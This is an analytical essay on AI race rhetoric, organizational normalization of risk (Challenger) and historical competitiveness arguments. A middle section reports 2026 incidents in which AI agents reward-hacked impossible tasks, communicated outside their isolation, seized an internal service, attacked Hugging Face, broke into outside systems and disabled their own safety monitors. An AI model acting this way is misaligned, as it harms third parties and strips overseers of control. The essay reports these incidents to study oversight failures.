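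Trump's critics question his motives too. The New Republic notes that he has spent millions of dollars on shares in companies with AI projects, including Nvidia and Microsoft. Reporters are right to cover a president's investments, and these are a reason to discount his assurances that nothing will go wrong. Campaign money explains his views less convincingly. The Otago Daily Times' *'Very negative forces' raising concerns over AI* reports that Elon Musk's political action committee had spent millions on Republican candidates, but Musk had just endorsed Amodei's proposal to slow down.

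Critics of the industry often accuse it of greed. Futurist Gerd's *Marc Andreessen's “Why AI Will Save the World”* called Andreessen's essay "self-serving", and Karpf made Anthropic's plan to go public part of his case against Amodei. Coxon's accusation that the companies are "gambling with our lives" concerns their conduct, and a company can answer a charge of recklessness by showing its safeguards. It can hardly disprove greed, since a greedy company and a sincere one might publish the same essay.

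People who accuse developers of neutralization are also tempted to question motives instead of checking claims, because speculating about what an executive needs to believe is easier than finding out how close his rivals are. But his claim about those rivals can be true whatever led him to make it.

### Whether the labels change opinion

No published experiment seems to have tested whether calling someone a doomer, a decel or a Luddite makes people less likely to believe them. The available polls don't measure this either. RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Faces Huge MAGA Backlash* (2026) cites a New York Times/Siena University poll from September 2026 in which 61% of likely voters opposed building AI data centers and 34% supported it. Republicans were almost evenly split. So Trump's attacks had not won over the public, but the poll cannot show what people would have thought without them, and many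 people oppose data centers because of noise or electricity bills.

Sacks's evidence that the other side's propaganda works is also weak. He cited a poll in which 83% of people in China but only 39% in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. But the two countries differ in many ways besides how much donors spend on warnings about AI. Adelstein adds that most Americans who worry about AI mention cheating, bias and lost jobs. If the donors' money had created the public's fears, more people would probably mention extinction.

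## How risk becomes normal inside organizations

An organization can also run a serious risk without anyone in it making an excuse. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this happened at NASA before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. She called this the normalization of deviance, meaning an organization comes to treat a departure from its own safety standard as acceptable.

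Vaughan went through the documents and concluded that nobody had knowingly risked lives. This contradicted the usual account. According to Psych Safety, a website about safety at work, the press and the Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident for the president, blamed managers for knowingly overriding engineers because of schedules and budgets.

### From one flight to the next

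The shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, and pairs of rubber O-rings sealed the joints against hot gas. The designers did not expect the gas to damage the rings. According to the Rogers Commission's report, gas eroded one of the rings by 0.053 inches on the second flight, in November 1981. Engineers blamed holes in the protective putty and changed how they applied it.

The erosion returned in February 1984. This time engineers calculated that it could go no deeper than 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed in a laboratory test, so they decided that some erosion was acceptable. In January 1985, after the coldest launch so far, they found soot where gas had blown past the first ring in two joints. Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, called this undesirable but acceptable. On a flight that April, one ring lost 0.171 inches and the backup ring behind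 it began to erode too. NASA imposed a formal constraint on further launches but waived it for each one.

Vaughan found the same steps in each round. A sign of danger appeared, NASA formally acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, NASA formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. Engineers then compared the next sign with the risk they had last accepted rather than with the original design. In 1981 they asked why there was any erosion, but by 1984 they were asking whether it would stay below 0.090 inches.

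Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* points out that the repairs looked successful because the shuttle kept coming back. Vaughan's later article *System Effects* adds that many parts behaved unexpectedly on every mission, so a damaged O-ring did not stand out.

The night before the last launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F. They did not have enough data to persuade NASA's managers, and their own managers withdrew the advice.

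### Engineers with nothing to neutralize

This account conflicts with neutralization theory. Sykes and Matza's delinquent knows the rule and has to justify breaking it, whereas NASA's engineers thought they were following the rules. They reviewed the evidence, filled in the forms and obtained the waivers. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes Vaughan as writing, "No one was playing 'Russian roulette'." The engineers felt no guilt about the erosion, so they had nothing to neutralize. A critic would be wrong to read "acceptable" in their files as a denial of injury, because the word recorded an engineering judgment.

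Not everyone had accepted the risk. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, warned his managers in writing that the joint could cause a catastrophe and kill people. Managers who had read such a warning are harder to describe as unaware of the danger. Vaughan answers that NASA's engineering culture expected arguments to be backed by numbers, and that managers who rejected an argument for having too few believed they were applying this standard properly. Her explanation is persuasive for the years of small decisions, but less so for the night before the launch, when the people who knew the joint best asked for a delay.

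The two theories call for different remedies. Reminding someone of the rule may help if he has been making excuses to himself, but it does nothing for someone who believes he is already obeying it. The second person needs a standard set earlier that he can't revise by himself, or an outsider who still finds the damage surprising.

### How an excuse becomes a routine

The two processes can also occur one after the other. The management scholars Ashforth and Anand (2003), in *The Normalization of Corruption in Organizations*, argue that corruption becomes normal through three processes that reinforce one another:

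- **Institutionalization:** a first corrupt decision becomes part of the organization's structures and routines.
- **Rationalization:** people develop self-serving beliefs that justify the practice.
- **Socialization:** newcomers learn to see it as permissible, or even desirable.

Anand said of most such cases that "the behavior creeps up on people" (University of Arkansas' *Business As Usual*).

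An invented example shows how this could work with the race claim. A manager at an AI company runs a test without the usual monitoring because a rival is about to release a model. He knows this breaks the company's standard, but he neutralizes that norm by telling himself that the race leaves him no choice. The test goes well, so the next team copies his timetable. A year later, a new engineer receives a timetable with no room for monitoring. Nobody mentions a rival to her, and as far as she knows she is breaking no rule. Testing without monitoring is now routine, so nobody has to defend it.

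Corruption is a much more serious charge than working to a tight timetable. Ashforth and Anand's model also starts with someone who does something wrong, while Vaughan's account may involve no such person. The combined theory therefore applies to an AI company only if someone once recognized that the practice was a shortcut. Critics could easily misuse the theory by treating even a company's silence about rivals as proof that the race claim had already made the shortcut seem normal. To support that conclusion, they would need a document from the time when someone still felt obliged to justify the practice.

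In some organizations, risk may become normal without an initial decision that members have to excuse. Jenkins and Delbridge studied a firm where employees had accepted lying as part of the work since its founding. An AI company founded to be more careful than its rivals could similarly teach recruits the race rhetoric when they join, before they have any particular decision to excuse.

### What OpenAI noticed before the attack

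The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 are the best test of these ideas, because the companies have published unusually detailed accounts. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR, examines the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and use weaknesses in software. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and were looking for a way to cheat.

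OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks. The table follows the company's own technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to | OpenAI mentions no halt |
| June 27 | A security alert led responders to a test whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
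| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service | They shut the service down, rebuilt it and made repairs, and testing resumed on July 7 |
| July 19 | Another alert pointed to the same kind of test | They stopped the tests, and the next day connected them to the attack on Hugging Face |

OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

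The June 27 decision looks like one round of Vaughan's cycle, in which staff noticed a warning sign, reviewed it, judged it tolerable and carried on. The July repairs also resemble NASA's work on the putty, because staff fixed the weakness they had found and resumed work. Agents were on the internet again by July 8.

Agents also often misbehaved in ordinary ways, just as every shuttle mission had anomalies. In reward hacking, a model earns a reward without doing the task as intended. OpenAI calls this a long-standing problem found in all current frontier language models, and says most cases involve nothing worse than finding answers on public websites or in earlier versions of a file. Someone who sees agents cheat every day could easily mistake a more dangerous kind of cheating for the usual kind.

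But two months is short compared with the years of erosion at NASA, and OpenAI's account suggests another explanation. The company reports that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board, or see why it mattered, although responders had come across it on June 27. Leaders cannot get used to a danger they haven't heard of. Vaughan called it structural secrecy when the way an organization divides its work keeps information from people who need it. She counted both structural secrecy and normalization among the causes of the *Challenger* decision, and structural secrecy seems to explain more of what went wrong at OpenAI.

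Newspaper reporting points toward a knowing decision. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that two employees warned top executives months before the attack. The executives answered that tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. If they agreed that the monitoring was inadequate and went ahead anyway, they differed from Vaughan's engineers and used the release date as an excuse. If they thought it was adequate, they may only have made a bad judgment. Their reported answer mentioned a deadline but no rival, so it is weak evidence about the race claim, even if competition is why the deadline mattered.

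Normalization is also more dangerous with AI than it was with the shuttle. The boosters stayed much the same while NASA's tolerance grew, but each new AI model is more capable, so a company can run a greater risk even if its tolerance stays the same. An impossible task in a test once did little more than spoil a score. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in this test, and that those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. With agents that could work for days without giving up, this familiar defect helped to cause an attack on another company.

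### Warnings that Anthropic's reviewers dismissed

Anthropic has described something closer to Vaughan's process. It uses automated monitors to look for flaws in its training environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains its models. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that reviewers sometimes dismissed warnings as false positives and so left flawed environments in use for too long. By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. Reviewers who see many false alarms have good reason to expect another, and could lower their standards without noticing. Overwork could also explain the dismissed warnings.

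Anthropic's models broke into outside systems in four incidents during security tests. In July, Anthropic described the first three as closer to operational failures, because an outside partner had left the tests connected to the internet and the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. It later withdrew that reading. The models had discounted much evidence that the internet was real, and Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about what they believed.

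The company had reported milder forms of the same behavior in earlier models, and it describes the incidents as more severe but not as a new kind of failure. That description may well be accurate, but it can also make the next incident less alarming, so a reader should check whether the company's limits stay in place when the severity rises.

The fourth incident took place in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August. This was a failure of detection. Staff had not seen the incident, so they had not judged it acceptable.

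### Evidence against normalization

Anthropic and OpenAI investigated these events, which they would have had little reason to do if they had come to see them as normal. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work, then widened the search to about 481 million after finding the fourth incident. It published the results and gave METR access to records and staff for an independent investigation. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, and stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible for the attack. Both companies also paused other work.

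Most of this happened after an outside shock, which limits what it can show. Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, and OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search. NASA, too, accepted an outside inquiry after *Challenger* and grounded its shuttles for more than two years. It then grew used to foam striking the shuttles during launch, until one strike led to the loss of *Columbia* in 2003. A company can tolerate warning signs, react strongly to the disaster that follows, and later start tolerating new warning signs.

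Anthropic's earlier decisions are better evidence that staff could still recognize a departure from the standard and get the company to act on it. In February it discarded three days of training on one of its most capable models after noticing signs of reward hacking. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, and during the freeze it flagged more than 10% of those in use as flawed. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. These steps came before the summer's disclosures and slowed the company down, although the only account of them is Anthropic's own.

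The outside investigation of OpenAI is less informative on this point because the investigators' agreement with the company excluded its safeguards and its handling of the incident, where any normalization would have been. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though Wijk and colleagues state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note. They saw more than a thousand transcripts and took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models.

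The companies' changes may matter more than their investigations. In June, OpenAI's responders could let a suspicious test continue. Under the new procedure, staff who receive a severe alert have 30 minutes to show that it is false, and if they can't, they should pause the work. This puts the burden of proof on the person who wants to continue, whereas on the eve of the *Challenger* launch it fell on the engineers who wanted to stop. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a warning, which should help if its reviewers have time to apply them.

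These rules only work if the monitors are running. In October OpenAI disclosed that two agents had disabled or weakened safety monitoring during internal coding jobs, and that it had found several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off (The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026)). OpenAI said it did not yet have "a satisfying explanation", which suggests it had not come to regard such incidents as routine.

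### Records that would settle the matter

OpenAI's incident log for June 27 should show why the on-call staff let the test continue. If they wrote that agents often behaved like this, they were judging the alert against behavior they had already accepted as normal. If they wrote that the test had to finish before a release, they were closer to making an excuse. They may also have misunderstood the alert, in which case neither normalization nor neutralization explains the decision.

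Investigators should also find out who received the internal team's observations in May, and whether the people who approved the restart on July 7 had seen them. The full replies to the two worried employees would show whether the executives who wrote them accepted that the monitoring fell short.

At Anthropic, the most useful records for studying how risk becomes normal are those of dismissed warnings. A new reviewer could recheck a random sample from each month against one fixed standard. If 5% of January's dismissals turned out to be mistaken, but 20% of June's, the original reviewers would have become worse at recognizing flaws. Their notes and workloads might show whether they had grown used to the flaws or were too rushed to look for them.

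To learn whether the race claim played a part, investigators would need to find the first team to take a particular shortcut and compare its reasons with those of later teams. If the first team cited a rival and later teams gave no reason, the shortcut would have started with an excuse and then become routine. If no team mentioned a rival, competition could still have shaped the schedule, but there would be no evidence that anyone used it to quiet doubts about the shortcut.

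Some of these documents may become public. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over the attack, and that attorneys general in other states have asked the company to preserve its internal records.

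## Competitiveness arguments in earlier industries

People in other industries have warned for more than two centuries that restraint at home would hand business to foreigners, and researchers can compare those warnings with what happened. With AI, even complete company records could not show whether a rival would have gained if a developer's staff had been more careful.

### The British slave trade

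Before 1807, William Wilberforce repeatedly asked the House of Commons to ban British merchants from shipping captives out of Africa. His opponents replied that foreigners would take over the trade. One member said in June 1804 that it would be "immediately taken up by other nations", according to *Commons Chamber*, Hansard's record of that day's debates. In an 1805 debate recorded in Hansard's *Slave Trade*, General Gascoyne claimed that five American ships were already preparing to expand their share. A member named Brooke asked, "would there be one slave less?" Sir William Young, who admitted a personal interest in defeating the bill, said, "We may abandon the trade, but we cannot abolish it".

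They also predicted great losses for Britain. Gascoyne feared the end of the colonial system and thought abolition would help Napoleon in the middle of a war.

William Pitt, then prime minister, had made a very different prediction in 1792. In the second of two abolitionist speeches by Wilberforce and Pitt, he doubted that France would take up the trade, because Saint-Domingue, which had taken three-quarters of the slaves for the French colonies, was in turmoil. He also calculated that other nations would need £1.5 million to £2 million to buy the 30,000 or 40,000 people Britain would no longer carry, and asked where they would find the money.

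Britain banned the slave trade in 1807, and the ban's opponents turned out to be largely right that foreigners would continue it. Eltis (2007), in *A Brief Overview of the Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade*, estimates that more than 80,000 people a year left Africa in slave ships between 1821 and 1830, close to the 85,000 a year in the 1790s. By 1850, most were going to Brazil and Cuba. Brooke had also predicted that ships would continue under the protection of other powers. History Today's *The Survival of the Nefarious Slave Trade* describes slave ships that sailed under the flags of countries without a ban. It also quotes a British consul who reported in 1838 that British businesses in Brazil depended on slave labor.

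Britain then spent decades forcing other countries to stop trading slaves, and by the 1840s it was using a tenth of its naval resources to do so. Brazil began arresting slave traders in 1850, and the last known voyage ended in 1867. Eltis points out that the price of slaves was higher than ever by then, so the trade would probably have continued if governments had not suppressed it. A later edition of the abolitionist Thomas Clarkson's *The History of the Rise*, published by Global Grey, claims that as many captives died while slave ships fled from the patrols as reached the Americas.

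The opponents of abolition were mostly right in their predictions for the next four decades, but this did not justify keeping the slave trade. Pitt thought that Britain should give up something so criminal "even though it should be retained by other countries". He added that if Britain refused, every other country could cite Britain as a reason to continue.

### The ten-hour day

In 1837, reformers wanted to limit work in British cotton mills to ten hours a day. The law then allowed almost every mill to run for 69 hours a week, an average of eleven and a half hours a day. The economist Nassau Senior wrote in *Letters on the Factory Act* that mills abroad usually ran for 13 hours a day or more, and that a ten-hour law would be "utterly ruinous".

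Britain exported three-quarters of the cotton goods it made. Senior expected higher prices to drive away foreign customers first, and warned that their business, "once lost", would be "irrecoverable". Foreign mills would sell more, which would let them produce more cheaply and take even more business from Britain.

He supported this with a calculation for a mill that has £100,000 of capital and sells £115,000 of goods a year. Each of the 23 half hours in its average day brings in £5,000 a year. The first 20 replace the capital, the 21st covers wear on the building and machines, and the last two produce the whole profit of £10,000. Senior concluded that if the mill closed an hour earlier, the profit would disappear.

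But a mill that runs for less time also uses less cotton and coal. Suppose the £100,000 is the mill's yearly spending, half on materials and half on wages. If it closed an hour earlier, its sales would fall to £105,000 and its materials would cost about £45,700. The owner's profit would fall, but he would still make about £4,300 if he paid the same wages as before, and about £8,700 if wages fell in line with hours.

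Senior got much of his information from mill owners. Karl Marx mocked him for this, calling his argument a lecture he had received from the Manchester manufacturers. Leonard Horner, a factory inspector, warned Senior that when businessmen discuss their profits, "their object always is to show for how little they work". Yet Horner agreed that a ten-hour day would have "the most fatal consequences", so even an official who distrusted the owners' figures accepted their forecast.

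Horner had better evidence about an earlier rule, which limited children under 13 to eight hours a day. Many owners had said it was impracticable to employ children in relays, with one group replacing another during the day. By May 1837, 524 of the 1,289 factories in his district were using relays.

A letter in The Spectator in May 1844 used trade figures to test the fear of foreign competition. Cotton exports were nearly as high in 1841 as in 1843, even though more machinery stood idle in 1841 than a ten-hour law was likely to stop.

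Parliament passed the Ten Hours Act in 1847. It covered only women and young people, but many mills could not run without them. Some owners evaded the law by working them in relays, until Parliament tightened it in the 1850s. British cotton exports nearly doubled in value during that decade, even though foreign mills kept their longer hours. Senior was therefore wrong that the industry would be ruined. Better machines and lower trade barriers contributed to the growth, so shorter hours may still have cost the mills something.

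### Ford and the Japanese

On April 27, 1971, Ford Motor Company chairman Henry Ford II and president Lee Iacocca met with President Nixon, who was secretly taping the meeting. According to Gareth Cook's *The case for (some) regulation, part 2*, the Department of Transportation had just required new cars to have passive restraints, such as air bags or automatic seat belts, which would save thousands of lives a year. Archivists later transcribed the tape because of a court order, according to the Nixon Library's *Automobile Safety and Air Bag Transcript*.

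In the transcript, which PBS's *Rollover* reproduces, Ford warned that if prices rose too far, Americans would "buy more foreign cars". Iacocca said Japanese companies were waiting to "eat us up alive". He predicted that the company's small car, the Pinto, which then cost $1,919, would cost closer to $3,000 than to $2,000 by 1975. He blamed inflation, pollution rules and safety rules, but thought the safety rules would make inflation "look like child's play".

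Ford conceded that foreign companies would have to meet the same requirements but complained that they paid lower wages. Iacocca put Japanese pay at $1.50 an hour, against $7 at Ford Motor Company. If an air bag took five hours of labor to build and fit, this difference would come to $27.50 a car. Japanese cars were already about $100 cheaper than the Pinto, so wages explain much less of the danger from imports than the two men implied. They also thought the department's estimate of the total cost was too low. Iacocca expected the new safety equipment to add $250 to a car, five times the department's figure.

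Nixon told his aide John Ehrlichman to look into the air bag rule, but said he would hear the other side before judging it. The Miller Center's log of his tapes shows that he discussed seat belts and their cost again that afternoon. The department soon postponed the rule, and air bags were not required in all new cars until the late 1990s.

Japanese companies still took about a fifth of the American car market by 1980. Iacocca was right to fear them, but the air bag rule was not in force, so it could not have caused their gains. High oil prices had made their small cars more attractive. Pollution rules may also have helped them, though not for the reason Ford gave. Honda designed an engine that met the strict new emissions standard without a catalytic converter, which improved its reputation in America.

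American safety officials estimate that frontal air bags saved more than 50,000 lives between 1987 and 2017. By the late 1980s Iacocca was running Chrysler, which was among the first American carmakers to make air bags standard.

### The makers of CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were used in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and cleaning fluids. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and in 1980 its Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to limit CFC production for other uses.

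Producers and users formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to oppose further limits. They argued that if America acted alone, its companies would suffer while foreign producers continued to damage the ozone layer. The argument was reasonable because CFCs do the same harm wherever people release them. The alliance also warned of disruption, since Americans owned about $135 billion of equipment that relied on CFCs.

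In 1986 the alliance and DuPont, the largest producer, announced their support for international limits. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required industrialized countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Developing countries had ten years longer. Members also had to restrict trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. The members later agreed to phase out CFCs, and eventually every country in the United Nations joined.

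The economist James Hammitt (2000) compared the EPA's early estimates of the cost of limiting CFCs with the prices CFCs later sold for. He found that the agency had overestimated the cost for the two most common CFCs but underestimated it for a third, used mostly as a solvent. Electronics companies, the main users of that solvent, found they could clean circuit boards with water or change their soldering so that the boards needed no cleaning. CFC smuggling became a serious problem in the 1990s, and scientists later traced a rise in emissions after 2012 largely to eastern China. Enforcement was imperfect, but production did not simply move to countries outside the agreement.

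### When production does move abroad

Battery recycling in North America is a recent case in which the fear was justified. In 2009, the United States cut the amount of lead it allowed in outdoor air by 90 percent. Meeting the new standard was expensive for recycling plants, which melt down old car batteries to recover the lead. Mexico's rules were looser, and trucks could easily carry old batteries across the border.

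In *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation* (2022), Shinsuke Tanaka, Kensuke Teshima and Eric Verhoogen studied the results of the American rule. Lead in the air fell sharply near the affected American plants, while exports of used batteries to Mexico rose and Mexican recyclers increased their production. Babies born within two miles of the Mexican plants became less healthy compared with babies born slightly farther away, so the rule protected Americans partly by moving the harm to people who had no vote on it.

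Economists have tried to measure how common such moves are. Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor (2008) examined American trade with Mexico and Canada between 1977 and 1986 and found that imports grew most in industries whose pollution-control costs had risen most. For the 20 industries hit hardest by regulation, they estimated that it changed net imports by an amount equal to more than half of the growth in trade. Rema Hanna (2010) found that American multinationals facing stricter air pollution rules increased their foreign output by about 9%.

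These are substantial effects, but they mostly concern industries with unusually high pollution costs. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato (2017) reviewed the research and concluded that environmental rules reduce trade, jobs and investment somewhat in the short run, but that these effects are small compared with those of factors such as wages, transport costs and the location of customers. A legislator who hears that a rule will drive an industry abroad should therefore ask how much the rule would add to the industry's costs and how easily the industry could move.

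### What made the warnings more or less accurate

| Case | Whom the rule bound | Whether foreigners gained |
|---|---|---|
| Slave trade | Britain first, and some rivals only decades later | Yes, until governments suppressed the trade |
| Cotton mills | Britain only | British exports kept growing |
| Air bags | Everyone selling cars in America | Yes, but while the rule was on hold |
| CFCs | America first, then nearly every country | Little lasting gain |
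| Battery recycling | America only | Yes |

Whether a rule binds foreign competitors depends largely on whether it applies to a product or to how the product is made. The air bag rule covered every car sold in America, so a Japanese company could not avoid it by building cars in Japan. The lead rule covered only plants in America. A country could require safety tests for every AI model sold to its citizens, including foreign ones, but a limit on training within its borders would not bind a foreign laboratory.

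A country can also act first and bind its rivals later, if it has the means. Britain had a navy, and the members of the Montreal Protocol could restrict trade. In both cases, the competitiveness argument was a good reason to seek wider rules but didn't justify leaving things as they were. Delay can still do great harm. Well over a million captives left Africa between 1831 and 1850 while Britain tried to stop other countries' traders.

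Industries also tend to overstate what a rule will cost. They have an interest in doing so, and they know more about their current methods than about those yet to be invented. Regulators overestimate too. Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson (2000) compared forecasts with results for more than two dozen regulations and found that forecasts of total cost were too high much more often than too low. One reason was new technology. Another was that some rules reduced pollution less than expected, which lowered their total cost without making them better value.

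This evidence doesn't show how likely a competitiveness argument is to be right. The best-known cases are famous because the moral stakes were high, somebody kept good records, or the outcome made a good story. Warnings that persuaded legislators to drop a rule are harder to study, because nobody learns what the rule would have done. Advocates of regulation, such as tobacco's critics, also like to retell failed predictions of ruin, while a small industry's move abroad may go unrecorded. The economists' samples are better, but they mostly cover pollution rules, and a factory that loses customers is a poor model for a country that falls behind in a military technology.

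### How AI may differ

A lead in AI might be permanent if it gave one country the decisive strategic advantage that Bostrom describes, because nobody could later impose rules on the leader. Britain could impose rules on slave traders decades after its own ban only because it was still strong. The possibility of a permanent lead makes the competitiveness argument stronger for AI than it was for cotton or cars. But Senior also said that cotton customers would be lost forever. He based this on a real advantage of large-scale production, but wrongly assumed that it would outweigh everything else. A claim that an AI lead would be permanent needs evidence of how quickly AI would improve itself and why rivals could not copy the results.

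The harm from AI might also be irreversible, which strengthens the case for restraint. The slave trade and unsafe cars killed people, but the societies involved survived and could change their rules. The ozone layer is slowly recovering. If an AI system killed everyone or permanently took control from people, nobody could correct the mistake. Lawmakers could undo a mistaken restriction, just as Parliament could have repealed the Ten Hours Act if the mills had started to close.

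## Race claims made to regulators and the public

Henry Ford II warned President Nixon about Japanese cars while asking for relief from a safety rule. AI developers have also made race claims to people who can give them contracts, subsidies or less restrictive laws. These statements are easy to find, but they may not reveal what the speakers tell themselves.

*Accounts* (Scott and Lyman, 1968) defines an account as "a statement made by a social actor to explain unanticipated or untoward behavior". People who make an excuse admit that the act was wrong but deny full responsibility for it, while people who offer a justification accept responsibility but deny that the act was wrong. A soldier who has killed can offer the excuse that he was obeying orders or the justification that the enemy deserved to die. In the AI race, "we have no choice" is an excuse and "democracies must lead" is a justification.

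An audience honors an account when it accepts the explanation, stops asking questions, and lets the relationship go back to normal. Whether it does so depends largely on what it already takes for granted. If friends ask a man why he drinks so much, he can answer "family problems", and they will probably drop the matter because everyone knows that family problems make people unhappy. Scott and Lyman point out that this answer can work even if he doesn't believe it. The success of an account is therefore evidence about the audience rather than about the speaker's beliefs.

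People also adjust their accounts to the listener. A man can tell his wife that he is gloomy because his team lost, but he can hardly tell his boss that. An audience may find an account too weak for the seriousness of what happened. People might forgive someone who carelessly let a pet turtle drown, but not someone who was just as careless with a baby. Similarly, a public that accepts competition with China as a reason for weak privacy rules could reject it as a reason for risking a catastrophe.

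### Who asked for what

In 2017, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which cites *The New Yorker* for this account, also reports that one official later concluded the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

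Mark Zuckerberg made the claim publicly in April 2018, after senators summoned him because the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned them that if they restricted American work on technologies such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes his notes for the hearing, which also contained the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. The claim was an account in Scott and Lyman's sense, because the senators had asked him to explain himself, but it gave a reason not to regulate Facebook and did not explain what had happened to the data.

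The National Security Commission on AI, a federal advisory body led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, reported in 2021 that China's progress should worry all Americans. It asked the government for more research money, a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties with commercial suppliers, and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. Nobody had accused the commission of anything, so its report was not an account, which is an explanation of past conduct. The same is true of much of the lobbying that followed, in which companies were arguing for a policy.

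By 2024, opponents of regulation were using race claims against particular bills. California's SB 1047 would have required safety tests before the release of powerful models. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website telling Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

In March 2025, AI companies sent the White House their suggestions for its AI Action Plan. OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Its submission mentioned China more than 30 times and, according to Transformer, cited China in support of every proposal. It asked for relief from state AI laws, looser copyright restrictions on training data, faster construction of data centers, and more government use of AI. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic asked officials to remove "regulatory and procedural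 barriers to rapid AI deployment", but also to develop the ability to test any powerful model quickly.

When Altman testified to the Senate in May 2025, senators from both parties were already describing AI as a race with China. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chaired the hearing, had named it "Winning the AI Race" and said America should beat China through innovation, not "European-style regulations". Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said "we want to win against China". Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

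Later that month, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The head of a technology trade group called the moratorium "important in the race against China", and advertisements used the line "we can't let China get the upper hand", according to Homeland Security Newswire's *The AI Race Isn’t Real*. In July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Many of the 99 senators believed in the race but did not accept it as a reason to stop states from protecting their residents.

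The White House published its Action Plan that same month. In the plan's opening, it declared that the United States was "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It promised fewer regulatory barriers, faster building of infrastructure, and more government purchases of AI, and it discouraged states from regulating. The administration had adopted much of what the companies had asked for as policy. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later applied the race claim to safety. When he ordered the armed forces to put AI into various military systems, he argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

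In May 2026, the race claim briefly delayed a safety measure. Donald Trump was due to sign an order letting developers voluntarily show the government their models before release. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026) reports that the draft allowed reviews 14 to 90 days before release. Trump postponed the order because, he said, America was leading China and he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". Reuters' *Trump postpones AI executive order, cites need to compete with China* (2026) cites a Semafor report that Elon Musk, Zuckerberg and David Sacks had pushed against the order.

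Less than two weeks later, Trump issued a new order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). Trump had not said which parts of the draft he disliked, but he evidently came to think that some government review was compatible with keeping the lead.

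By September, several developers no longer agreed with the president. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supported a coordinated slowdown for safety, but Trump rejected it because he saw AI as a contest with China. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Xi Jinping's position with Trump's wish, later that month, to leave AI "exactly where it is".

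### The charge that the race is manufactured

In her Transformer article, the journalist Yi-Ling Liu argues that technology companies have promoted the idea of a race with China to advance their own agenda, including military contracts and looser rules. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told her. If that is true, everyone in Washington now accepts the race as fact, and a speaker who mentions it no longer has to prove it.

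Liu based much of the article on research with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others. Rendall and colleagues cite *When the Chips Are Down*, a paper by the same four people. Ó hÉigeartaigh also wrote *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, so these works do not independently confirm one another.

Liu discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation that Dustin Moskovitz supports. She also names the foundation among the groups that seem to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking. It paid for research at two think tanks and for a program that placed AI specialists in government. Her willingness to criticize Transformer's main funder makes her article more credible. But the foundation's role also complicates her argument, because some of the people who spread the idea of a race were worried about catastrophic risks and had no product to sell.

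Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, thinks weakening regulation would not help a country win the AI race, though he does not test whether the race is real. One of his reasons is that leads in AI disappear quickly. The performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. A country gains little by giving up safety for a lead that lasts only months. But supporters of racing could also cite the narrowing gap, arguing that a country could lose such a small lead through a short delay.

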